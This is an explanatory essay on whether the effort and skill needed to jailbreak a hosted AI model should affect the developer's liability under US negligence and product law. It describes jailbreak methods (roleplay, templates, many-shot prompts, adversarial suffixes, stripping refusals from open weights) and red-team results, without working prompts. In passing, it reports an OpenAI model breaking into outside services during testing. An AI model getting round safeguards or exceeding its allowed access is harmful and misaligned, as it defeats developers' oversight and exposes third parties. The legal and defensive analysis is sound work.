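# Attacker effort and sophistication as a measure of developer fault for circumvented AI safeguards

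## What does it mean to get around an AI model's safeguards, and when could that be the developer's fault?

Safeguards are the measures companies take to stop the AI models they offer to the public from giving harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon or working code for a cyberattack. People regularly get around them. If harm follows, the injured party may sue the developer, and the two sides will probably disagree about how hard the safeguards were to defeat. The developer may argue that the attack was too sophisticated for anyone to have prevented, and the injured party may answer that one sentence was enough to get around the safeguards.

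That disagreement raises the question of whether a developer's fault should vary with how easily someone bypassed its safeguards. It also raises the more practical question of whether the money, time or number of attempts a bypass takes could serve as the standard for deciding whether safeguards were good enough. Both answers depend on how safeguards work and on what lawyers mean by fault.

### Safeguards on a hosted model

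Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning that the developer controls the model and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Users see the model's answers but have no access to its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a study of how US injury law applies to AI developers, describes the protections that this continuing control makes possible.

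The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer takes a model that can already produce fluent text and trains it further, on examples and feedback, to decline harmful requests. Separate programs called filters check both the user's request and the model's answer, and block what looks dangerous. The developer can also monitor the model's intermediate reasoning or internal activity for signs that a harmful answer is coming. Automated systems and human staff look for suspicious patterns of use, and the developer can cut off an account. Some capabilities are open only to users who have proved their age or profession. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it also began sending requests on some sensitive topics to a less capable model.

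Each layer has gaps. A text filter, for example, may miss a request that the user has encoded or spread over several messages. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore recommends filters only as one part of a stack, which it compares to an aircraft that can land after one engine fails. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that developers were by then adopting this approach, called defence-in-depth. It also cites tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, still got through about half the time. Ramakrishnan calls the protections for hosted models "decidedly imperfect" but substantial.

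Hosting matters a great deal here, because the picture is different once a developer publishes the weights. Anyone who holds them can, with modest technical skill, retrain the model until its refusals are gone, and the developer's filters and account checks no longer stand in the way. Researchers are working on safeguards that would survive this, so far without success, according to Ramakrishnan. For an open-weight model, then, bypass is cheap more or less by default, and the argument about fault moves to whether the developer should have released the weights at all. The two questions above are about hosted models, where the developer has real choices about how hard a bypass will be. (The line is not perfectly clean. Some developers let customers retrain a hosted model through the API, which can also strip out safeguards, though there the developer can at least watch for it and suspend access.)

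### What a jailbreak demands of the attacker

A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much effort and skill they require.

A one-line roleplay request is among the easiest ways to get around a model's safeguards. The user presents the harmful question as part of a story, or claims to be running an authorised safety test. This takes seconds and requires no technical knowledge.

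The next method is to copy a template that someone else has worked out and posted on a forum, and paste in a request. Copying is as easy as roleplay, but the template may have stopped working, since providers patch exact prompts that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues expected verbatim public prompts to do worse for this reason, and mostly took the underlying ideas from public sources and wrote new versions. An attacker who can rewrite prompts this way gets more out of a forum than one who can only paste them.

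A third kind is the many-shot jailbreak, which Cem Anil and colleagues described in 2024. The attacker fills a very long prompt with invented exchanges in which an AI complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. Writing or generating the examples takes more work than writing a roleplay line, but the idea is simple and takes little expertise to apply.

The adversarial suffix, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is a more technical method. It is a string of characters, often meaningless to a human reader, that a computer search has optimised to make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when the string is added to the end. Running the search takes programming skill, computing power and, in the original version, access to some model's weights. The finished string can work on other requests and sometimes on other models, but Timm and colleagues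 still class the search as expensive.

The many-shot prompt and the 2023 suffix date from a period when developers relied mainly on refusal training, and an attack that defeated the training had little else to get past. An output filter adds another barrier because it examines the answer, and a strange prompt does not by itself make a harmful answer look harmless. Anthropic deployed such filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI put several layers of defence around its ChatGPT Agent that July. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues reported testing 1,500 combinations of known techniques in search of universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a subject area (their threshold was 75%). They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They credit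 the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI.

That result covers only fixed prompts. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that query the target repeatedly and adjust to its responses because of their cost, but noted that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. So although the 2023 suffix is old, automated search is still a current method, with newer versions published in 2026.

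### Effort and sophistication

When judging a developer, it helps to distinguish attacker effort from attacker sophistication, because people often call an attack "sophisticated" when they mean that it took a lot of work. Attacker effort is the time, money, computation or number of attempts that a bypass takes. Attacker sophistication is the skill, special knowledge, tools and access that it requires.

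An attack can take a lot of effort and little sophistication, or the reverse, and the FAR.AI test includes examples of both. In one part, a program assembled 1,000 jailbreaks by drawing techniques at random from a pool, regardless of which were known to work. In the other, a single experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems in order to test them) assembled 500 from the same pool. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks were universal, about one in sixteen, compared with 385 of the expert's, or roughly three in four. Someone running the random search needs many attempts but little judgement about what works. The expert could expect to succeed within a try or two, so the attack itself takes little effort, but the skill behind it took years to acquire.

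The random search in the first example looks unskilled only because skilled people had already built the tool, collecting and adapting 67 techniques and writing the software to combine them. A tool or template can contain its makers' expertise, so people who use it later can benefit without learning the techniques themselves. The two positions in the imagined lawsuit are therefore less opposed than they sound, because one sentence may have been enough to get around the safeguards, and it may also have taken an expert to know which sentence to use.

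The measured effort needed to get around the safeguards on today's leading AI models differs by a factor of more than a hundred between models.

### Negligence

This section discusses American tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. It is mainly state law that judges have developed case by case. Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

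Negligence is, roughly, harm through carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, that they suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the model to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage, which the criminal could not have done if such safeguards had been in place. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that the company is liable under existing law.

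Much of the dispute in a real case would be about breach. The duty is normally one of reasonable care, and a defendant breaches it by leaving out precautions that a reasonably prudent person would have taken. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a commentary on the first chatbot lawsuits, lists the main considerations as the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm, and the burden of adequate safeguards. A developer can take reasonable care and still suffer a jailbreak, so a successful jailbreak does not by itself establish breach. Courts also consider industry practice, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that they generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence.

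To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the developer's breach. Suppose a developer carelessly omitted an output filter, but the attacker's method would have passed any filter then available. The omission was a breach, but it did not cause the harm. Ramakrishnan finds that in practice courts are fairly lenient with plaintiffs on this point, often letting a jury hear weak evidence of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

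The connection between the defendant's conduct and the harm must also be direct enough, and a later act by someone else, such as a deliberate jailbreak, can break that connection. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to let third-party misuse excuse a defendant only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have warned publicly about serious misuse of their own models, so many of them would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. But foreseeability is a flexible standard, and courts have sometimes shielded manufacturers, including gun makers, from liability even for misuse that anyone could have predicted. States may well reach different answers about AI.

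### Design defects and strict liability

If a court treats an AI model as a product, the plaintiff can also bring a design-defect claim, which focuses on the product rather than on the developer's conduct, the focus of negligence. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law-school casebook, reprints the most influential modern definition, from the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law. Under that definition, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. After a jailbreak, the plaintiff would point to a specific missing feature, perhaps a filter that a competitor already used, and argue that the model was not reasonably safe without it.

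California offers plaintiffs a choice of two tests for whether a product is defective. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way". Plaintiffs can instead rely on a test that weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Misuse is a complete defence for the manufacturer only if it was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the injury. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury may still assign part of the blame to the person who misused the product.

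Product liability is only partly strict liability, meaning liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care, though lawyers often apply that label to all of it. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a unit that departs from its intended design, however carefully it was made. Claims about the design itself involve a judgement of reasonableness, and one California court has said that negligence and strict liability merge in such cases. Whether AI models count as products is unsettled, although a federal trial court in Florida has treated a chatbot as one.

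True strict liability also exists outside products law, for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a populated area. If courts or legislators added AI development to that list, a plaintiff would have to show that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Whether the jailbreak took one sentence or a month of computation would therefore no longer matter as evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan argues against strict liability for misuse. In his example, the developer of a model that teaches programming exceptionally well would be liable for every pupil who went on to steal from a crypto wallet. He also doubts that fault would disappear. When it is unclear whether the model made the difference, he expects judges to keep weighing how careless the developer was, without saying so.

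## Why should the attacker's effort bear on the developer's fault?

No rule of negligence law makes fault depend on how hard an attacker worked. If effort matters, it is because it helps a court answer a question it already has to decide. That question could be what the developer should have expected, how burdensome prevention would have been, whether the attacker's act broke the causal link, or how much control the developer had over the output. These questions lead to different rules. Effort could work as a threshold, so that a developer is not at fault if a bypass takes more than a set amount of effort. It could work as a sliding scale, where courts demand more robust safeguards as the danger rises. Or it could be one piece of evidence among others.

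### Foreseeability

The simplest argument is that a careful developer would anticipate bypasses that are easy to find. If a one-line roleplay request gets past a model's safeguards, many users will try something like it soon after release, some of them by accident, and any competent tester would have tried it beforehand. Few users would try a string of characters that took a month of computation to find, and a competent tester might not have tried it either.

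Whether an attack was foreseeable, though, depends heavily on how one describes it. If the developer only had to foresee that "someone will jailbreak this model", a month-long attack is as foreseeable as a one-line request, because the description fits every model. Almost no jailbreak, even an easy one, is foreseeable if the developer had to predict that "someone will type this exact sentence". *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, accepts that AI failures can be foreseeable as a class even when nobody could have predicted the particular failure, but argues that this only helps to show that some duty of care existed, and leaves open how to divide the fault among several people. For jailbreaks, a court can learn something from the attacker's effort only at an intermediate level of description, such as "someone will claim to be running an authorised test". A developer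 can list the known techniques at that level and try them.

What a developer foresees also depends on how thoroughly it tests. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, and that the companies best placed to discover it through testing currently have the least incentive to do so. Rane mostly discusses systems that fail without an attacker, such as self-driving cars, but the argument also applies to safeguards, since a developer that never tests them may be honestly surprised by a one-line bypass. Ramakrishnan adds that the prospect of liability can itself discourage companies from investigating risks, presumably because an internal report describing the jailbreak before release would be damaging evidence against them. The standard therefore has to be what reasonable testing would have found, whatever the developer actually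 knew.

On this argument, the attacker's effort is evidence of how careful the developer was. If an amateur got through in ten minutes, a competent testing team would very likely have found the same gap. A difficult attack is weaker evidence that the developer was careful, since the developer may have known about the attack for years and done nothing (optimised suffixes have been public since 2023). *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a framework in which courts would treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the care its makers took, and the ease of a bypass would fit naturally into that inquiry.

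### The cost of precaution

Easy bypasses also tend to be easy to fix. Once a developer knows that a certain kind of roleplay gets past its safeguards, it can train the model on examples or adjust a filter. Defending against someone who will spend weeks looking for an unknown gap takes much more work, because the developer has to look for it too.

The standard way to weigh precautions against risk is the Hand formula, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 the crew of a tug adjusted the lines holding a row of barges at a Manhattan pier. The barges broke loose, and one of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker and sank. Her owner's attendant had gone ashore the day before. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions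 (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The case is relevant to jailbreaks because the owner was at fault for failing to guard against other people's carelessness, which it had good reason to expect in a crowded wartime harbour.

Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand applied differs somewhat from the one modern economists have named after him. Economists usually compare the extra cost of each further precaution with the extra harm it prevents.

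To apply the formula to safeguards, suppose that 1,000 people a year get past a model's safeguards with a roleplay line, and that each causes $5,000 of expected harm. A better filter would cost $2 million a year and stop all but the 50 people with the skill and patience to beat it. It would prevent $4.75 million of harm a year (950 × $5,000), so a developer that goes without it is negligent under the formula. A second upgrade, also costing $2 million a year, would reduce the 50 to 40. It would prevent only $50,000 of harm a year, so going without it would be negligent only if each misuse caused more than $200,000 of harm.

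| Safeguards (invented figures) | Yearly cost | Misusers who get through | Expected harm | Cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | $0 | 1,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
| First upgrade | $2 million | 50 | $0.25 million | $2.25 million |
| Both upgrades | $4 million | 40 | $0.2 million | $4.2 million |

The attacker's effort is not a term in the formula and matters here only because it changes how many people get through. If someone posts a working template on a forum the day after the first upgrade is released, that number may go back to 1,000, even though the jailbreak took just as much effort to discover.

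Higher stakes can also make the developer negligent even when the bypass takes the same effort. Suppose the 50 remaining people want help with a biological weapon, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm per misuser is then $1 million. The second upgrade costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of harm, so the developer is now negligent for leaving the bypass open.

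The burden of a precaution includes its cost to legitimate users. If the first upgrade wrongly blocks 500,000 requests a year and each mistake costs the user $2, the upgrade's full cost is $3 million, still less than the $4.75 million of harm it prevents. If each mistake costs more than $5.50, the upgrade is no longer worth it. If the second upgrade made the same number of $2 mistakes, the harm per misuse at which it breaks even would rise from $200,000 to $300,000.

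A safeguard that is easy to bypass may still be hard to fix without making the model wrongly refuse legitimate requests. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Developers have substantial control over how freely a model answers these questions, and if they had to pay whenever a user relied on an answer to harm themselves, they would have reason to make the model refuse far too often. A user might also get the dose by falsely claiming to be a nurse. This takes no effort, but the developer can prevent it only by refusing real nurses too or by checking credentials. Conversely, some laborious attacks are easy to stop. An attack that needs thousands of queries from one account may fail if the developer suspends accounts after their first hundred suspicious queries.

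Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, worries that developers will use this sort of reasoning to excuse almost anything, by weighing the harm from their systems against enormous promised benefits such as a cure for cancer. The objection is strong if developers compare all of AI's benefits with all of its harms, but much weaker if they are deciding whether to add a particular filter, because the benefits of cancer research count against the filter only if it hinders that research.

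In practice, courts seldom do the full arithmetic. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that when someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts look at whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. They do not consider whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to focus just as narrowly in AI cases, on whether the company used well-established safety practices. A developer that skipped the first upgrade would then do badly if its competitors already had the filter. Courts might never consider an experimental second upgrade, even where the stakes would justify it.

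Still, the cost argument is the best case for a sliding scale. How hard a bypass should be depends on how much harm it could do and on the expense and wrongful refusals that making it harder would cause.

### Causation

The causal argument is that a sufficiently determined attacker replaces the developer as the legal cause of the harm. Peter Henderson set it out early, in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023). In his example, a terrorist group uses elaborate prompts or retraining to get past a model's safeguards, and the model's creator argues that the group's actions broke the causal link between the creator's conduct and the attack. Krook, writing mainly about UK law, would allow this defence for jailbreaks only when they are sophisticated, and thinks it would be unconscionable for a company to keep weak safeguards and then rely on the defence.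 The developer would have to prove who the user was and that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that the developer's safeguards were sufficient.

This argument leads to a threshold, because an intervening act traditionally either breaks the causal link or leaves it intact. But it is hard to explain why effort should break the link. American courts mostly consider whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse, which brings back the problems of foreseeability. A safeguard against misuse is also meant to stop people who are trying to misuse the model. If a developer carelessly leaves one out, the omission is careless because such people might come along, so their determination seems a poor reason to excuse it. Juries can also be sceptical of attempts to shift blame. Rane notes that Tesla, in litigation over a fatal Autopilot crash, argued that the driver should have stepped in,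 and the jury was unconvinced.

Krook's own version also depends mostly on the condition that the safeguards were sufficient. A court that has found them sufficient has in effect found that the developer took reasonable care, and it hardly needs a further finding that the jailbreak was sophisticated. That leaves the ordinary but-for requirement, which the plaintiff cannot meet if the attacker would have beaten reasonable safeguards too. But whether the attacker would have beaten them depends on what better safeguards would have stopped, and the hours the attacker spent are only a rough guide to that.

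### Control

Krook traces the philosophical argument from control to Andreas Matthias, who described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but it is hard to hold them responsible when a machine that learns behaves in ways they can neither predict nor control. Applied to jailbreaks, the argument is that a model that gives dangerous instructions at the first request is behaving more or less as its developer left it, while output that someone extracts after weeks of manipulation is largely that person's work.

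This seems right when the developer really has handed over control. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that copies a model's weights and carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the university may be liable if a patient gets a wrong diagnosis, but the original developer is not, unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

The argument is much weaker for a hosted model, and sometimes it supports the opposite conclusion. An attacker who sends 10,000 queries over a month gives the developer 10,000 chances to notice, which arguably makes the developer's failure worse. The argument works better for effort that the developer cannot see, such as a search that the attacker runs on a downloaded model before sending the hosted one a single finished prompt. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Weil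 said that the case against a hosted model's provider is a lot stronger if some safeguard would have detected the harmful use and shut it down. Ramakrishnan takes a similar view of a developer that fails to install readily available monitoring that would have picked up strong signs of a suicidal user's distress.

Control comes in degrees, so it fits most naturally into the division of damages. A jury that blames both a careless developer and a malicious user could assign the user a larger share where the user did more to produce the output. This would also be a sliding scale, but it would determine each side's share of the damages, not whether the developer breached its duty. But the user may be impossible to find or have no money, as the interviewer in The Cognitive Revolution says of scammers. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, if a jury puts 90% of the blame on an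 anonymous hacker, the victim collects only a tenth of the damages.

### A threshold, a sliding scale or a piece of evidence

A threshold has practical advantages. A developer could test against it before release, an insurer could price the risk, and a judge could dismiss a weak case without a trial. Courts already use all-or-nothing rules to protect ordinary business. Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers have no duty to check that their customers have valid driving licences. He thinks courts may also need to limit the duty of care in many AI misuse cases and dismiss some early. General-purpose models have so many uses that a developer will struggle to foresee every misuse or insure against it. He rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse, but he leaves open where the limits should lie.

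A fixed amount of effort would be a crude limit, as the invented example shows. Suppose the first upgrade raises the cost of a bypass from almost nothing to $3,000, and the law sets the threshold at $1,000. The developer would escape liability whether the bypass produced phishing emails or weapon designs, although in the weapons case the second upgrade would have prevented five times its cost in harm. Another developer, whose model costs $900 to bypass, would be liable even if reaching the threshold meant turning away millions of honest users. Higher thresholds for more dangerous subjects would help with the first problem but not the second.

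The sliding scale handles both problems, but it requires reliable numbers that nobody has, such as how many people would misuse a model if doing so were slightly harder. Treating effort as evidence is less demanding. The plaintiff can show that an amateur got past the safeguards in a minute, or the developer can show that experts failed for weeks, and the jury considers this along with the stakes and competitors' practices. Negligence law already treats industry practice this way. Weil told The Cognitive Revolution that even meeting the industry standard does not establish reasonable care, because a whole industry can be careless at once.

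Treating the attacker's effort as evidence of the developer's fault therefore fits existing law best, and the Hand formula explains why that evidence is relevant. This approach is flexible, but it gives developers little advance notice of how much robustness will be enough.

### Whose effort counts

Even as evidence, effort is useful only if the court measures the right attack, and the attack that actually happened can mislead. An attacker might spend three weeks on an automated search against a model that would have given the same answer to a one-line roleplay. Judged by that search, the developer looks careful, but only because the attacker did not realise that the safeguards were nearly worthless. A second developer with identical safeguards would look negligent if its attacker had tried the roleplay first.

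A better measure of the developer's care is the cheapest sufficient attack, meaning the least costly attack that would have worked at the time, whether or not anyone used it. It depends on the safeguards and on what attackers could do, and it does not vary with who happened to turn up. It also fits the Hand formula, since most misusers will take the easiest route they can find, and that route largely determines how many of them get through. And a court can use it when the attacker has disappeared and left no record of the work. (Someone does need access to the model as it was on the day, so the developer of a hosted model would have to keep old versions and their filters.)

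For almost any model, some short prompt that works probably exists and takes seconds to type, so most of the effort in an attack is in finding the prompt. If no working jailbreak was in circulation, the measure has to include the discovery effort, which is what it takes to find one for the first time. If a working template was already on a public forum, the relevant figure is the reuse effort, which is what it takes to apply a jailbreak that someone else has found, and that may be close to zero. The definition needs the words "at the time" because a trick that researchers discover a year later is poor evidence of what a careful developer could have prevented.

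Skill raises a similar problem. In the FAR.AI test, the expert needed far fewer attempts against Grok 4.5 than the random search did. A court that counted only attempts would treat the expert's route as the easiest, though very few people could take it. It would make more sense to also count the time or money a typical misuser would need to acquire that skill or hire someone who has it.

One objection is that this measure depends on the developer's weakest point, however good its other defences are. To some extent security does depend on the weakest point, because an attacker needs only one way in. But an easy attack does not by itself prove breach. The court still has to decide whether closing the gap was worth the burden, and in the case of the false nurse it may well conclude that it was not.

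The attack actually used remains essential for causation. In the earlier example, the attacker spent three weeks when a line of roleplay would have worked, and the developer was careless to leave the roleplay gap open. If the precautions a careful developer would have taken against roleplay would also have stopped the three-week search, the carelessness caused the harm and the developer should pay. If they would have stopped only the roleplay, this attacker would have got through anyway, and the plaintiff loses despite having proved carelessness.

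### If fault does not matter

Some scholars would avoid most of these questions by applying strict liability to AI developers. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, made a similar proposal after an OpenAI model broke into several outside services while the company was testing it with few safeguards. Porcaro would let a victim recover in full from either the hosting company or the user, and argues that judges and juries would then no longer have to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care requires. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, so courts would have to extend it to reach stolen data or financial loss.

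Under strict liability, the attacker's effort would be irrelevant in court, but the developer might well buy the same safeguards. In the invented example, a strictly liable developer pays for whatever harm remains, so its yearly bill is $5 million with no upgrade, $2.25 million with the first and $4.2 million with both. It therefore buys only the first, as it would under negligence. But the victims of the remaining 50 misusers recover their losses, $250,000 in total, whereas under negligence they would get nothing from the developer.

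The two rules produce different safeguards when someone else bears the cost of a precaution. Suppose the developer could stop the last 50 misusers by making the model refuse the whole topic, which would cost nothing to implement but would cost honest users $3 million a year. Under strict liability, this would save the developer $250,000, so it would probably go ahead unless it lost at least that much business. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for misuse is that developers would bear all the costs of their models while capturing only part of the benefits. Weil has suggested elsewhere that governments could subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would have strong reasons to suppress the particular outputs that might get it sued, and that a subsidy precise enough to correct this would be very hard to administer.

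Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would reduce the problem, but someone would have to decide which capabilities qualify. A model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself might be an easy case. Ramakrishnan asks whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code, would also qualify. He thinks the only reasonable way to draw the line is to assess how much risk each capability creates and make other judgements that are already made more openly under negligence law.

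On deliberate misuse, Weil is closer to this position than his general support for strict liability suggests. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he would want strict liability only where the risks to outsiders exceed the benefits to them. Otherwise he would use negligence and look for a mitigation that a reasonable person would have adopted. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make developers liable for an AI system's wrongful conduct only if neither the user nor any intermediary intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. Someone who jailbreaks a model to cause harm usually intends the result, so the bill would not cover most of the cases at issue here. Weil has not given up the broader idea. Harvard College (2026) listed a February 2026 talk by Weil defending strict liability together with insurance requirements and punitive damages.

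Product liability law could also inadvertently make the attacker's effort irrelevant. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, described the problem in July 2026. The 1998 restatement treats a malfunction, like a manufacturing defect, as a departure from the product's intended design. An airbag's intended design is a set of physical triggers, so an airbag that follows them has not malfunctioned even if a passenger is injured. Developers usually define an AI safeguard, by contrast, by its goal, such as filtering out harmful content. Every harmful answer that gets through is then a departure from the design, and the developer is strictly liable no matter how good the filter was or how hard the attacker worked. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises developers for the measures they adopt to reduce harm.

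Geistfeld would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning that it cannot stop everything. That would probably make effort relevant again, because even people who know that filters are imperfect would expect one to stop a one-sentence attack. But the test may not suit jailbreaks well, because the victim is often a stranger who never used the model or saw the warning. A developer could also lower consumers' expectations by announcing that its safeguards are weak, which would not protect the stranger.

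## How does older law treat safety measures that are easy to defeat?

Long before AI jailbreaks, courts ruled on defeated safety devices, including gates on factory machines, child guards on cigarette lighters, ignition locks and passwords. No court in these cases made the attacker's effort a separate test, but the ease of the bypass often affected the outcome, usually as evidence of something else.

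### Machine guards in New York

The leading New York case favours manufacturers. Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at Plastic Jewel for about three weeks when a plastic-moulding machine caught his hand in October 1971. Reed-Prentice, which made the machine, had fitted a safety gate over the moulds, with interlocks (switches that stop the machine from running while the gate is open). Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which the gate made impossible, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's plastic window. The interlocks still let the machine run with the gate closed, and Robinson's hand somehow went through the hole.

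In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), a jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice, the manufacturer of a machine whose safety gate had a hole cut in it by the buyer, Plastic Jewel. The New York Court of Appeals dismissed the claim. It held that a manufacturer must sell a product that is safe at the time of sale, but need not design safety features that nobody can circumvent, even if the circumvention is foreseeable. Reed-Prentice had in fact foreseen the hole. Its staff had seen two identical machines running with holes in their gates, and it had written to Plastic Jewel to complain while refusing to change the design.

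Judge Fuchsberg, dissenting, thought this was ordinary negligence. Plastic Jewel had bought three such machines before, cut the same hole in each, and repeatedly asked for a safer design. According to expert testimony, controls that kept both of the operator's hands occupied would have cost $200, and a vertical gate $400 to $500. The plaintiff seems to have an easy case under the Hand formula, because the manufacturer had seen the danger for itself and either precaution would have cost less than 2% of the machine's $28,000 price. The majority did not weigh the cost against the danger, because it treated the hole as Plastic Jewel's responsibility alone.

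Six years later the same court limited the rule. Pablo Lopez was operating a forklift when a roll of paper fell on his head and left him quadriplegic. Clark Equipment had sold the forklift with an overhead guard, but someone had removed it. A trial judge, relying on *Robinson*, dismissed the part of the claim based on the missing guard. The New York Appellate Division reinstated it in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1985) because the guard came off easily and the forklift was more versatile without it, so a jury had to decide what uses Clark had intended. The New York Court of Appeals affirmed in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), citing evidence that Clark had purposely built the forklift to work without its guard. Neither court found Clark liable, and both held only that the claim should go to a jury.

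The courts in *Lopez* treated easy removal as evidence of how the manufacturer meant people to use the machine. This is narrower than a rule about effort, under which a manufacturer would be liable if the bypass took a spanner but not if it took a saw. Effort would also be a weak way to distinguish the cases, since cutting a hole in a plastic window is not very hard either.

*Cacciola v. Selco Balers, Inc.* (E.D.N.Y. 2001) shows how narrow a manufacturer's liability for an easily defeated safeguard can be. Cacciola injured his arm in a baler, a hydraulic press for cardboard boxes, after someone had disabled its interlock with a piece of wire. His expert cited a federal workplace-safety rule to the effect that "a safeguard that can easily be made ineffective is no safeguard at all". The judge excluded the testimony, partly because the expert had never examined the machine, and ruled for the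 manufacturer. Cacciola's only basis for calling the interlock switch too accessible was that somebody had bypassed it, which would make every bypassed switch too accessible. The manufacturer had put the switch nine feet off the floor, which the judge considered reasonable care. *Lopez* did not help Cacciola, because nobody had designed the interlock to be bypassed.

The excluded expert had proposed something close to an effort standard. He conceded that nothing is tamper-proof, and said that a designer should therefore make sure a bypass takes significant effort and tools, not just wire that is already lying around. The judge thought the expert had no study or relevant experience to support his opinions. A plaintiff who made this argument about an AI model would have more evidence, since researchers now measure how hard models are to jailbreak.

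In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), the New York Court of Appeals looked more closely at the quality of the safety device itself. Jessica Bowers, aged 16, lost an arm when a machine for digging post holes caught her jacket. The owner had removed a plastic shield after it broke repeatedly and had not replaced it, although doing so would have cost $40 and taken half an hour. The companies that distributed and sold the machine relied on the defence from *Robinson*. The court held that this defence does not apply automatically if the safety feature may have been badly designed. One engineer testified that the shield had occasionally hit the ground during field tests, yet the manufacturer never tested how many such knocks it could survive. The court upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million, in which the jury had assigned two thirds of the fault to companies that made or sold the machine.

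Judge Smith dissented, pointing out that an intact shield would have prevented the accident. Smith wrote that *Robinson* would be meaningless if it protected only manufacturers who had not been negligent, because a plaintiff must show negligence to win a design case anyway. The objection is somewhat persuasive, and it leaves the boundary between the two decisions unclear. A manufacturer can probably still rely on *Robinson* when a customer disables a sound safety device, but the decision gives it much less protection when the device predictably fails.

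### Child guards on lighters

Disposable lighters sold in the United States must have a guard that makes them hard for young children to use. Many adults find the guard annoying and pry it off. In January 1998, six-year-old Josue Colon set fire to his shirt with a BIC lighter whose guard was missing. BIC knew that customers removed the guards and had bought some of the tools sold for removing them.

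In *Colon Ex Rel. Molina v. Bic USA, Inc* (2001), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York did not let BIC rely on *Robinson*. The judge reasoned that factory machines typically have trained adult operators, who can claim workers' compensation if injured, whereas children are constantly around household products. A jury could reasonably have found the lighter dangerous because it still worked without its guard. But this claim failed because the family had no admissible evidence that a lighter could be built to stop working once the guard was removed.

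The family also pointed to two patented BIC designs with guards that were harder to remove. The judge said a determined adult could still have removed them, so nobody could show that either design would have prevented this accident. A claim over a jailbreak could fail for the same reason if a better filter would only have slowed the attacker down.

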